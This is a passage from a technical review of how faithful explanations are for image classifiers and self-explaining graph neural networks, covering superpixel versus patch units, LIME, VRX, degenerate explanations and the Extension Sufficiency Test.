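Smaller receptive fields mostly go with better scores. On the two classification tasks, nodes with either of the two smallest receptive fields do much better than nodes that cover the whole image. But the narrower WiGNet, whose nodes overlap, beats i-WiViG on RESISC45 and on liveability. On liveability, i-WiViG does slightly worse than even the whole-image encoder. Obadic and colleagues still prefer their own encoder, because overlapping nodes produce graphs in which a window links to itself and fine details are hard to make out. This is a good argument that removing the overlap makes the graphs easier to read, but it doesn't support the claim that doing so makes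 the ranking more faithful.

Small fields might also raise this score by making the edges necessary, without making the method any better at ranking them. If every node already contains information from the whole image, the edges have little to add, and the rescaled curves will mostly show noise. With small fields, the network has to use its edges to combine information.

Tomczyk and colleagues provide a cleaner test of locality. Their classifier, IsoPartFormer, divides a bird into six parts and processes each in isolation. It then computes an edge for each of the 15 pairs of parts, using only the pixels of those two parts. The score for a class is the exact sum of the part and pair terms, so information cannot pass unseen through a chain of neighbouring parts. In a version without edges, the researchers compared the same frozen transformer with and without isolation. Isolation raised its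 faithfulness score from 0.53 to 0.85 and lowered accuracy only from 89.9% to 89.2%. In the finished classifier, the contribution assigned to each part had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part from the image, compared with 0.34 for the best of six rivals.

They also asked 33 people to predict a classifier's decision from its explanation, a kind of study that region graphs still lack. People were right 51.5% of the time with IsoPartFormer, 46.5% with ProtoViT and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer. It was a small pilot, and each type of explanation came from a different classifier, so some classifiers may have been more predictable than others.

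These results support locality much more than they support contours. The windows in i-WiViG are squares on a grid that cut through ships, roofs and roads, yet its explanations still improved on the two classification tasks. IsoPartFormer's parts do follow the bird. When Tomczyk and colleagues refined how the program finds parts, its finest parts matched the birds' annotated anatomy much more closely, but accuracy stayed at 89.2% and the faithfulness score at 0.85. The classifier uses the six coarser parts, which may have changed less, so this is only weak evidence that the shape of a unit matters less than keeping other regions out of it.

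## Are regions better units of explanation than pixels or square patches?

The encoder comparison in i-WiViG suggested that excluding outside pixels from a unit matters more than the unit's shape. To test shape directly, researchers have to train the same classifier on regions and on squares, then score both sets of explanations the same way. Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues (2024) did this with vision transformers in *A Spitting Image* and added a control.

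### One transformer, three ways to cut up an image

The experiment compares three versions of the network, all trained on ImageNet. One uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels. Another uses random cells, made by scattering points over the image and assigning each pixel to the nearest one, so their borders don't depend on what the image shows. The third uses superpixels, built by merging each pixel with its most similar neighbour and then repeating the merging on the resulting regions. Four rounds give about as many regions as there are squares, 256 on average for an image of 256 by 256 pixels, though the number varies between images.

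Every unit in a transformer must have the same number of features. The superpixel version therefore stretches the box around each region to a fixed size, blanks the pixels outside the region, and adds measurements of the region's position, shape and texture. This version is about 80% accurate, the same as with square patches, and random cells reach 79%.

Aasan and colleagues compared three methods of explaining each network. Attention flow multiplies attention weights across layers to estimate how much each unit contributed to the final classification step. Prototype PCA scores each unit's final features along the main direction in which they vary, after adding typical features of the predicted class. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the results. LIME used the same set of about 64 SLIC regions per image for all three networks.

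The scores are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are Fid+ and Fid− averaged over four cutoffs: the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%. Comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low. The table gives the figures from Aasan and colleagues' poster, with comprehensiveness first:

| Explanation | Squares | Random cells | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.244 / 0.543 | 0.236 / 0.591 | 0.244 / 0.520 |
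| Attention flow | 0.160 / 0.664 | 0.223 / 0.685 | 0.259 / 0.558 |
| Prototype PCA | 0.206 / 0.710 | 0.209 / 0.691 | 0.256 / 0.592 |

With attention flow, superpixels clearly beat squares on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Random cells, which don't follow objects, achieve nearly two thirds of the gain in comprehensiveness but make sufficiency slightly worse. With prototype PCA, random cells make little difference. Following image boundaries therefore seems to help, though by less than the comparison with squares alone suggests.

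The LIME row supports a different conclusion, because it uses the same regions to explain all three networks. Squares and superpixels tie on comprehensiveness, and superpixels are only slightly ahead on sufficiency. Most of the advantage in the other rows therefore seems to come from how finely each network's own maps can mark the image, not from how the networks decide. LIME on the square network has better sufficiency than attention flow on the superpixel network, and its comprehensiveness is only 0.015 lower. LIME can therefore provide roughly equally faithful region-based explanations without changing the classifier's input.

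Aasan and colleagues found that the superpixel network still works well, without retraining, when it receives squares or random cells instead. Its explanations could therefore be scored with each kind of unit while the weights stay fixed. This would be a cleaner experiment than comparing three separately trained networks.

### Later networks mostly compare accuracy

In 2026, Avelar and colleagues gave SLIC regions and grid squares to the same small transformer. Each region kept all its pixels and a mask of its shape, so it lost much less information than a region reduced to an average colour. On Fashion-MNIST, the best versions with regions and squares tied at 87.9% on the validation images. On CIFAR-10, squares scored 75.5% and regions 67.0%. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet that they cut into about 256 units per image, regions scored 67.7%, while the paper gives both 67.3%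 and 67.9% for squares. Regions may therefore be about as accurate as squares when an image is cut into 256 units, but Avelar and colleagues didn't test whether regions explain anything better.

Aasan, Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Hierarchical Visual Tokenization*, made the step that builds the regions trainable. Their larger network reached 83.2% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 81.9% for squares under the same training, but it used about 246 units per image and the square version used 197. They also fitted the regions to an existing network built for large 32-by-32-pixel squares, and its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 83.1%, again with more units. The main experiments cover classification, segmentation and conversion to vector graphics, but not faithfulness.

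How a network describes a region also affects what a highlight means. *Superpixel Tokenization for Vision Transformers* (2024) presents SuiT, which averages a convolutional network's features over each SLIC region. Those features can draw on pixels outside the region, as with the squares that stored ResNet features. Stretching each region to a fixed square avoids this, but *Beyond Patches* (2026), a paper on searching for clothes by their attributes, argues that stretching can distort an object's structure. For example, a long, thin sleeve becomes a wide block.

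### Equal numbers, unequal areas

A removal test can be unfair even when both methods divide the image into the same number of units, because the units can differ in size. *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) divides each image into 196 superpixels to match the 196 squares of a standard transformer. Every square covers 256 pixels, but a superpixel of clear sky can cover many more and one on a broom handle far fewer.

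Suppose two classifiers both recognise a dog that fills 30% of a photograph. One receives 20 squares, each covering 5% of the image, and the dog fills six of them. The other receives 20 superpixels. Two of them make up the dog, with 15% of the image each, and the other 18 share the background. Both classifiers respond to the dog in exactly the same way:

probability of "dog" = 0.10 + 0.80 × visible share of the dog

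Both explanations also rank the dog's units first. Here is how far the probability falls from 0.90:

| What the test hides | Squares | Superpixels |
|---|---|---|
| The top two units | 0.27 | 0.80 |
| Everything except the top two units | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| The top 10% of the image by area | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| The top 30% of the image by area | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Counting units makes the superpixel explanation look far better on both necessity and sufficiency, although the classifiers and the rankings are equally good. The difference comes entirely from hiding 30% of the image instead of 10%. The bias can also favour squares. If the classifier relied on the dog's collar, a superpixel around the collar would hide less of the image than a square over it.

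An equal-area test plots the probability against the share of pixels hidden rather than the number of units. When a region is too large for the next step, the test has to hide only part of it, as in the third row, which hides two thirds of one superpixel. The test should also hide random regions with the same total area, to measure how much the probability falls when that much of any photograph is hidden.

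The cutoffs in *A Spitting Image* are percentages of each explanation's map. If they are percentages of pixels, the hidden areas are roughly equal, but LIME can't select just 1% of an image because its 64 regions cover 1.6% each on average. If they are percentages of units, the scores are biased in the same way as in the dog example.

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs into either a grid of 49 squares or regions grown from 49 SLIC centres, and used each division to explain the same three pixel classifiers. To score an explanation, they hid the image in equal steps of about 11% of its pixels, once starting with the most influential pixels and once starting with the least influential. The score is the difference between the average probabilities in the two runs. Because the classifiers are the same, any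 difference in score between squares and regions comes from the explanations.

Even this test leaves the outline visible. Filling the loop of a 6 with grey leaves a loop that still looks like part of a 6. Filling a dog-shaped superpixel with grey leaves the silhouette of a dog, while filling a group of squares leaves only a blocky version of it. If a classifier can recognise the silhouette, the probability it gives to "dog" will stay high, and the region will look less important than it is. One control would be to paint the same grey shape onto a photograph of an empty field. If the probability of "dog" rises, the outline alone affects the prediction.

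When Pihlgren and Främling compute explanations, they soften the outline of each hidden region by hiding it less towards its border. Their setting hides the centre of a 32-pixel square by about 79%, but the centre of a long strip five pixels wide by only 20%. Softening therefore makes the edges less informative, but it barely hides thin regions.

### How LIME uses regions to explain a pixel classifier

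Pihlgren and Främling's classifiers take ordinary pixels and have no information about the regions. This is also how LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) has worked since Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. Superpixels are useful here because changing a single pixel seldom affects a classifier's answer. To explain one prediction, LIME works as follows:

1. Divide the image into d regions.
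2. Make many altered copies, each with a random set of regions hidden under a flat colour. Record each copy as a list z of ones (visible) and zeros (hidden).
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability p of the original class.
4. Give more weight to copies that resemble the original. A common choice is π = exp(−D/σ²), where D is the distance between z and a list of all ones, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
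5. Fit a simple model g(z) = b + w₁z₁ + … + w_d z_d by making the sum of π × (g(z) − p)² as small as possible.

The weight wᵢ is the importance of region i. In the dirty-glass example, the probability of "6" is 0.95 with both the loop and the speck, 0.90 with either one, and 0.10 with neither. If these are the only two regions and LIME weights all four combinations equally, the fitted model is

g = 0.29 + 0.425 × loop + 0.425 × speck

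LIME correctly gives the loop and the speck equal importance, with a weight of 0.425 each, which is also their Shapley value in the earlier example. But LIME's fitted model predicts an impossible probability of 1.14 for the intact image, and 0.29 when both parts are hidden. A sum can't represent the rule that either part is enough. The fit accounts for 72% of the variation in the classifier's output (R² = 0.72).

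Calling LIME "local" is also misleading when an image has many regions. If LIME hides each of 100 regions with a probability of one half, 8,000 copies of the image will probably not include any with fewer than 30 regions hidden. Even the copies weighted most heavily for being closest to the original are therefore far from it, so LIME has the same off-distribution problem as every other removal test.

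### The answer depends on the segmentation

The explanations LIME can give depend on how the image is divided into regions. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold et al., 2019) studied a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells the network had classified correctly, the study compared LIME's top region with the area people had marked. The match was 0.52 with Quickshift (LIME's default segmentation method), 0.96 with SLIC and 0.98 with Compact-Watershed. Tuning Quickshift's settings raised its score to 0.89.

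They tuned the other methods to maximise this score too, but it measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. The highest figures are also suspicious. They are supposed to be Jaccard indices, but small disagreements along a region's border would normally keep that index well below 0.98. If the calculation counted background that both LIME and the people left unmarked as agreement, a tiny region in the wrong place could score 0.95, and methods that make small regions would have an advantage.

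One response has been to look for more meaningful regions. *LIMEcraft* (2021) found that automatic superpixels can put different objects in one region and that adding noise to an image can change LIME's explanation, so it lets an expert choose the regions. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) instead gets its regions from Segment Anything, a large segmentation model, and arranges them in a hierarchy, so that a user can move from a whole object to its parts. These regions are easier to recognise, but the paper acknowledges that the fitted model uses only the segments, as with SLIC, and none of the segmentation model's other information. If Segment Anything returns a dog and its collar as one region, LIME can't separate their effects until someone splits the region.

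Pihlgren and Främling tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula. With thousands of randomly altered copies per image, the four formulas they tested that way, including LIME's, had average scores between 24.0% and 25.8%. With only 50 copies, LIME's formula fell to 6.8% while two simpler ones scored 16.0%, probably because LIME then has to fit 50 numbers (49 weights and b) to 50 results. Pihlgren and Främling conclude that segmentation affects the score much more than the choice of formula. Spreading each region's score smoothly over nearby pixels also gave better results on average than giving every pixel in a region the same score, which counts against hard-edged units.

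Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, tried LIME on scanned invoices, budgets and forms. Their classifier was an ordinary ResNet, and they compared superpixels with plain grids and with boxes around text, found by text-recognition software. They also measured how well LIME's rankings agreed when they repeated it with new random copies:

| Regions | Agreement between runs | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
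|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and a 30-by-10 background grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

A plain grid of 16 squares does better than SLIC on every measure except deletion, where lower scores are better. Some of that advantage comes from having fewer units, since agreement fell steadily as the researchers divided the background more finely. With SLIC, LIME's model accounts for only 22% of the variation in the classifier's output, so its weights describe the classifier poorly.

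The text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, but the comparison isn't quite fair because of another form of the equal-area problem. Adding the whole background as one more region cuts the insertion score from 0.76 to 0.18, so the version with text boxes alone probably leaves the background visible throughout, while the others restore it piece by piece.

Telnoff and colleagues' best evidence concerns a shortcut like the speck. Many documents in their dataset carry an identification code that reveals the class, and earlier research found that networks rely on these codes in 25–50% of predictions. LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15 of 60 images. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only five of those 15 images, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

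The researchers attribute this to SLIC merging the code with the surrounding background. Cutting the code into several pieces could also hide it, because the classifier may still recognise the code when one piece is missing. The sample favours text boxes because it includes only images where text boxes had ranked the code first. The researchers also didn't erase the codes to confirm that these 15 predictions depended on them. Even so, a user who saw only the SLIC version would probably have missed a shortcut known to affect this dataset. Regions that follow visible boundaries don't necessarily isolate what the classifier relies on.

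### When a second network does the explaining

LIME assumes that each region adds a fixed amount to the score. Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, use a GNN instead, so that their explanation can include relations between parts. Their method, VRX, works like this:

1. For each class, find a few visual concepts that matter to the original network, such as the grill, bumper, wheel and ladder of a fire engine. A gradient heat map restricts the search to the foreground.
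2. Cut a new image into patches, run each patch through the original network separately, and match its features to the concepts.
3. Build a structural concept graph for every candidate class. Its nodes are the concepts, and each edge stores the positions of the two concepts it joins. A concept that is missing from the image gets a placeholder.
4. Train a GNN on these graphs to reproduce the original network's probabilities. Some training images have one concept hidden.
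5. Use the GNN's gradients to score how much each concept and edge counted for or against each class.

For a school bus, the resulting picture shows which parts and relations supported "school bus" and which counted against "fire engine". This is easy to read, but the scores describe the GNN. Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. Suppose the original network recognises a 6 by the speck, and the concepts include only pieces of pen stroke. If the speck and the loop always appear together, the GNN can match every prediction by using the loop. An explanation that is faithful to the GNN would then be wrong about the original network.

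The same question applies to LIME. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) points out that LIME first approximates the classifier and then interprets the approximation's weights. LIME at least fits a new model to each image, and R² shows how poor the fit is. But even a perfect fit would show only that the two models' outputs agree on the altered copies of that image.

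Ge and colleagues therefore went back to the original network, Xception, and edited 119 images that it had misclassified. In each, they replaced the concept that VRX had identified as the cause of the error with a better example from another image of the correct class. Only five images remained misclassified. When they pasted in random patches instead, 117 remained misclassified, and when they replaced good concepts with equally good ones, 115 remained misclassified.

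This is evidence about Xception itself, because its own predictions changed. But pasting in a convincing fire-engine wheel adds evidence for "fire engine" whether or not the old wheel caused the mistake. Random patches add no such evidence, and swapping one good concept for another adds very little. A stricter control would paste an equally convincing part over a concept that VRX had not identified as a cause of the mistake, leave the good concepts in place, and check whether this corrects the prediction as often.

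The evidence about relations is weaker. When Ge and colleagues moved a fire engine's wheels into the sky, the scores of the edges to the wheels fell. The GNN receives positions as part of its input, so this drop mainly shows that the GNN uses them. It would be evidence about Xception only if Xception's output changed correspondingly.

They trained another network on toy buses, tanks and military vehicles, with each class photographed in a single pose, and tested it on all three poses. VRX attributed most of the errors to the relations between parts. Adding 450 images of the military vehicles in all three poses raised accuracy from 50% to 60%, while adding 450 in the original pose didn't help. The diagnosis was right, but the researchers had created the pose problem themselves, so they could have predicted the remedy without VRX.

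## Can a highlighted structure have nothing to do with the decision?

VRX can mislead because it explains a second network instead of the original one. A self-explaining GNN avoids that problem, but its extractor could still pass on the answer through its choice of subgraph, as in the earlier example of a black corner patch that stands for a 6. Azzolin and colleagues prove in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* that common training objectives allow this. They call a highlighted subgraph a degenerate explanation if it encodes the predicted label but has no bearing on how the network inferred it.

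### Counting red and blue nodes

Their example is an artificial dataset of 5,000 graphs. Each graph has up to 100 red and blue nodes, linked at random, plus one green node and one violet node that are linked to nothing. The task is to decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. The green and violet nodes don't help, because every graph has exactly one of each.

A network could still solve the task like this:

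- The extractor counts the red and blue nodes. It highlights the violet node if there are more blue ones, and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "more blue" if it receives the violet node, and "not more blue" if it receives the green one.

Given a graph with 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, the extractor highlights the violet node and the classifier correctly outputs "more blue". The network classifies every graph correctly, but a user would conclude that violet nodes indicate a blue majority, when the answer came from the 100 red and blue nodes that the explanation leaves out.

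The classifier used only the highlighted node, as designed. But the counting happened in the extractor, which the explanation doesn't cover. Swapping green and violet in both rules would even produce a second network with the same predictions and the opposite explanations.

### Why the training objective allows it

The theorem assumes that the graphs have what Azzolin and colleagues call an anchor set, a set of nodes, one for each class, that all appear in every graph. The green and violet nodes form an anchor set for the two classes above. The theorem covers five self-explaining designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, which is trained with a penalty on explanation size. For each design, an extractor that highlights the correct class's anchor node and a classifier that maps this node to the label can together reach the lowest possible expected loss.

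The theorem assumes that the graph fully determines its label, and that the extractor gives every node one of two scores (low or high) and highlights at least one node.

In the proof for GSAT and SMGNN, the loss has two parts, a classification loss and a penalty on the explanation. The classification loss is zero because every answer is right and fully confident. GSAT's penalty is zero for a node left at the reference probability r and ln(1/r) for a node raised to 1. SMGNN's penalty grows with the share of nodes highlighted. Since the extractor has to highlight something, both penalties are as small as possible when it highlights only the anchor node.

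This only establishes a tie, because highlighting a single red or blue node would incur the same penalty. A second theorem allows codes made of several nodes, which can differ from graph to graph, and shows that the loss with such a code is never higher than with any explanation at least as large. For example, with r = 0.7, each fully highlighted superpixel adds 0.36 to GSAT's penalty, before weighting, so highlighting a loop of 12 adds 4.3. If the classifier can answer perfectly from either the loop or a single background superpixel, GSAT's objective favours the background superpixel.

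Both theorems prove that degenerate solutions exist, but not that training will find them.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

Fid− and Fid+, the standard scores for sufficiency and necessity, can both miss this failure. Suppose a graph has more red nodes than blue, so the network highlights the green node. Fid− removes everything else, which leaves red and blue tied at zero, so the answer is still "not more blue". Fid+ removes the green node, and the classifier outputs 0.5 because it now receives neither of its signals. The green node therefore looks both sufficient and necessary. Tests that only remove edges also miss the failure, because the network counts nodes.

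Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test, or EST:

EST = the largest change in the network's output over all graphs G′ with S ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

S is the explanation and G is the original graph, so the test covers every graph that contains the explanation and adds nothing new. If the explanation is really sufficient, none of these graphs should change the answer. There are far too many to try, so in practice the test works like this:

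1. Keep the highlighted part and remove each other node with a probability of one half.
2. Remove each remaining edge outside the explanation with a probability of one half.
3. Run the whole network, including the extractor, on what is left.
4. Repeat, here 50 times, and reject the explanation if the answer changes even once.

Most earlier scores average over many changes, which can hide a rare but revealing one. EST uses the largest change instead.

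### What ordinary training produces

Azzolin and colleagues then trained networks in the ordinary way, with settings meant to encourage short explanations. On MNIST superpixel graphs, two designs learned the task:

| Network | Accuracy | Match with the ink (AUROC) | Explanations rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSAT | 94.7% | 0.83 | 2.4% |
| SMGNN | 86.8% | 0.43 | 99.5% |

GSAT highlighted the digit and some of the background around it. SMGNN classified most digits correctly but highlighted background. Self-explaining GNNs can therefore produce useless highlights without anyone intending it, though not all of them do.

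The comparison isn't quite fair to SMGNN. The researchers made its penalties 100 times stronger than in their standard set-up, where it reached 89.9% accuracy, but left GSAT at its usual settings. They don't report how many explanations EST would reject for SMGNN with the weaker penalties.

It is also unclear whether SMGNN was passing on a code. Its scores on the digits were sometimes so low that no superpixel reached the cutoff for being highlighted, so the researchers stretched each image's scores to run from 0 to 1. If the original scores all lay between 0.01 and 0.02, stretching them would make a few superpixels look decisive even though the classifier received them all at similarly low weights. The classifier might then have recognised the digit from the ink in the normal way. The highlights would still be wrong, and EST would be right to reject them, but the cause would be the scoring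 rather than a hidden code.

GSAT's success may come from its reference probability, r. With r = 0.7, the classifier usually still receives most of the ink, so the extractor has little need to pass on the answer. On the coloured-node graphs, where the researchers set r to 0.3, EST rejected 59% of GSAT's explanations. In the run they inspected, GSAT typically highlighted one red node or one blue node, which doesn't show that the network had to count all the red and blue nodes.

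The theorem doesn't cover DIR, because DIR always keeps a fixed share of the graph, but DIR can fail in the same way. When it could keep only 1% of each coloured-node graph, it still classified 98.0% of the graphs correctly, and EST rejected 70% of its explanations. In the run the researchers inspected, it highlighted the violet node for one of the two classes.

### Testing the tests

To check the faithfulness scores, Azzolin and colleagues trained networks to highlight irrelevant regions chosen in advance. For the digits, these were background superpixels near the corners, which differed from digit to digit.

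The manipulation did little harm to accuracy. GSAT fell from 94.7% to 93.8%, while SMGNN rose from 89.9% to 95.3% and DIR from 41.8% to 94.7%. The researchers suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can help a network learn. But they trained the manipulated networks for up to 1,500 passes through the data instead of 200, and without the usual penalties, which may account for some of the gain. A company that controls how its model is trained could use such explanations to hide what the model relies on.

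The benchmark counts how many of these false explanations each test rejects. As a check, the researchers also trained networks to highlight the whole digit and the superpixels around it, which should be sufficient. The ranges cover the three network designs:

| Test | False explanations rejected, digits | False explanations rejected, coloured nodes | Sufficient explanations rejected, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
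| Fid− | 65–93% | 12–32% | 1–22% |
| Fid+ | 38–58% | 15–27% | – |
| Removing random edges from the complement | 99% | 0–11% | 1–15% |
| Swapping in another complement | 99% | 0–3% | 35–86% |
| EST | 100% | 48–49% | 1–7% |

EST is the only test that does well in all three columns, though it leads Fid− and Fid+ partly because it gets more attempts. Fid− and Fid+ make one change to each graph, while the other tests, including EST, make 50 and need only one to succeed. On the digits, removing random edges works almost as well as EST. EST's advantage is much clearer on the coloured nodes, where edges don't matter.

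Another weakness of the digit results is that the false explanations are tiny and the sufficient ones are large, so a test that just rejected small explanations would also do well. The benchmark needs a third kind of network, one that relies on a single small patch and highlights it, such as the classifier that outputs "6" whenever it receives the speck.

EST catches only about half of the false explanations on the coloured nodes, partly because it works mainly when the numbers of blue and red nodes are close. If a graph has 60 blue nodes and 40 red ones, removing half of them at random eliminates the blue majority in 2.8% of draws, so 50 draws have a 76% chance of changing the answer at least once. With 70 blue nodes and 30 red ones, that chance is only 0.2%. The researchers raised the rejection rate for GSAT to about 65% by using more draws.

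EST can also reject a faithful explanation, because some of the cut graphs will be off-distribution and one odd output is enough for rejection. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider approving a misleading explanation worse than rejecting a good one.

EST can also make the opposite error because, by definition, it measures only sufficiency. It can't detect irrelevant material in an explanation, so an explanation that highlights the whole graph always passes. On a set of short texts, GSAT gave nearly every word a score close to 1, and EST rejected none of its explanations. On the scan from the laboratory with the dirty glass, EST would also accept an explanation that highlights only the loop, although the speck alone would have produced the same answer.

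### A convincing highlight that hides a clue

Background highlights look suspicious, but Azzolin and colleagues also built a case where the highlights don't. They gave two opposite corners of each digit image a colour that identified the digit, then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its surroundings. Both networks reached almost 100% accuracy, and their highlights looked as a person would expect.

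When the researchers gave the corners the colours of a different digit, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. When they blacked out the digit and left the corners unchanged, accuracy fell to about 9%, roughly what guessing would give. The networks relied on both the digit and the corner colours, but the explanations highlighted only the digit.

EST rejected 54% of these explanations for GSAT and 51% for SMGNN. Removing random edges rejected 16% for GSAT and none for SMGNN. Recolouring the corners revealed far more than any of these tests, probably because a network that loses the coloured patches can often still use the digit, while a wrong colour pushes it towards a wrong answer. Changing a clue directly is therefore the better test when someone already suspects that clue, and EST is more useful when nobody knows what to suspect.

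### Explanations that change on a second run

An easier check is to run the network on its own explanation. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that if the highlighted part contains the information required for the prediction, the network should highlight the same part again. They found that it often doesn't, and that the changes are mostly in parts labeled unimportant in the datasets.

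Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, trace this to message passing. The extractor scores each edge using the values of the two nodes it joins, and those values depend on messages from other nodes. In the three-superpixel example, B's value after one round was 0.5. If the first explanation gives the edge from A a weight of one half, B receives only half of A's message in the second run, so B's value falls to 0.4. The edge between B and C may then get a different score, although C has not changed.

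They suggest that a network learns firm high or low scores for some edges and leaves the rest to depend on their surroundings. Their correction lowers the score of any edge that changes:

new score = first score × (1 − η × change)

Here η sets the strength of the correction, and negative results become zero. Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.90 and then 0.50, while an important one scores 0.80 and then 0.78. With η = 1, their corrected scores are 0.54 and 0.78, so the important edge now ranks first. The correction improved the match with the marked explanations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and increased computation by only 4–6%. Results for Fid− were mixed, and the datasets contained molecules and planted patterns but no images.

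This correction mostly addresses a different fault. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, found that when the penalty on size is too weak, explanations include many irrelevant edges and differ between training runs. Azzolin and colleagues found degenerate explanations when the penalty was strong. Strengthening the penalty to remove irrelevant edges may therefore push the network towards using the explanation as a code for its prediction.

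Self-consistency doesn't rule out a code either. Suppose the coloured-node network highlights the green node and then runs on that node alone. The input now has no red or blue nodes, which counts as a tie, so the network highlights the green node again. The explanation is self-consistent but irrelevant to the decision. Tai and colleagues also propose fine-tuning networks to make such pairs of explanations agree, but the two explanations already agree here, so this would not discourage highlighting the green node.

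### Proposed repairs

One fix is to give the network a better way to express rules that don't fit into a subgraph. In 2025, Azzolin and colleagues introduced the dual-channel GNN, which combines a self-explaining GNN with a simple second model. The second model adds up each feature over all the nodes and applies one set of weights to the totals. A small network then learns how much to use each channel.

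When counting colours on graphs with only red and blue nodes, the dual-channel network used the second model and reached 100% accuracy. Removing the subgraph channel barely changed accuracy, but removing the second model reduced it to 50%. The learned weights form a readable rule that compares the number of blue nodes with the number of red ones.

On MNIST superpixel graphs, however, the network used only the subgraph channel, and accuracy stayed within a point of the ordinary versions. This makes sense, because the totals for a region graph are little more than the overall brightness and the sums of the coordinates, which barely distinguish a 6 from a 9. Using the benchmark's edge-free classifier as the second channel might work for digits, but that channel's rule would no longer be easy to read. The current dual-channel design leaves digit classifiers as exposed to degenerate explanations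 as before.

An independent model can also check the highlighted part. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that when a selector and a predictor are trained together, the selection itself can encode the prediction. Their test, EVAL-X, uses a separate predictor trained on arbitrary subsets of the input. Because this predictor never trained with the selector, it shouldn't associate a particular black patch with a 6.

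Azzolin and colleagues report that later work found ways to fool this test. They also object that it doesn't suit graphs, because removing random nodes can change the correct label, for example when the task is to count colours. That objection is weaker for digits, since a 6 with a few superpixels missing is usually still a 6, so EVAL-X would be worth trying on region graphs.

The B-cos network from Groß and colleagues avoids the problem more directly. It has no extractor whose choice of subgraph could encode the answer. Its explanation divides up the score of the whole network, not just the second half.

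### What do coarse units contribute?

Superpixel digits contain many regions that a code could use. Nearly every scan has black regions near its corners, and the classifier can identify each one by its coordinates. SLIC doesn't produce exactly the same regions in every image, so these regions are not a strict anchor set, but the second theorem doesn't require one.

A pixel grid is no safer from this failure, though. It has the same 784 positions in every image, and many of the outer ones are always black, so it fits the definition of an anchor set better than a region graph does. The failure comes from training an extractor and a classifier together, whatever the units are.

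Coarse units may even make it easier to detect when a highlighted structure has nothing to do with the decision. If a test removes half the pixels of a 6 at random, the remaining dots still form a 6. Removing half of its superpixels leaves large gaps in the strokes, so the network's answer is more likely to change, which would show that it depended on the missing ink.

How far information travels before the extractor selects units probably matters more than the size of the units. To encode the digit in a corner patch, the extractor has to score that patch using information from the whole image. The networks that Azzolin and colleagues tested make this easy, because in every layer each node also receives a sum over all the nodes in the graph. In a GNN with two ordinary rounds of message passing, a corner patch would receive information only from regions at most two steps away, which often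 wouldn't include the digit. Limiting the receptive field, as i-WiViG does for other reasons, might therefore block this kind of encoding if the limit also applied to the extractor, but Azzolin and colleagues didn't test this.

Contour graphs have no background nodes, so an extractor would have to build its code from pieces of the stroke. It would have fewer options, but the code would be harder to spot. If a network highlighted a corner for every 7 and an end point for every 2, most people would accept these as reasons, even if the choice were arbitrary. The contour system that Lapin and colleagues built can't fail this way, because it has no extractor.
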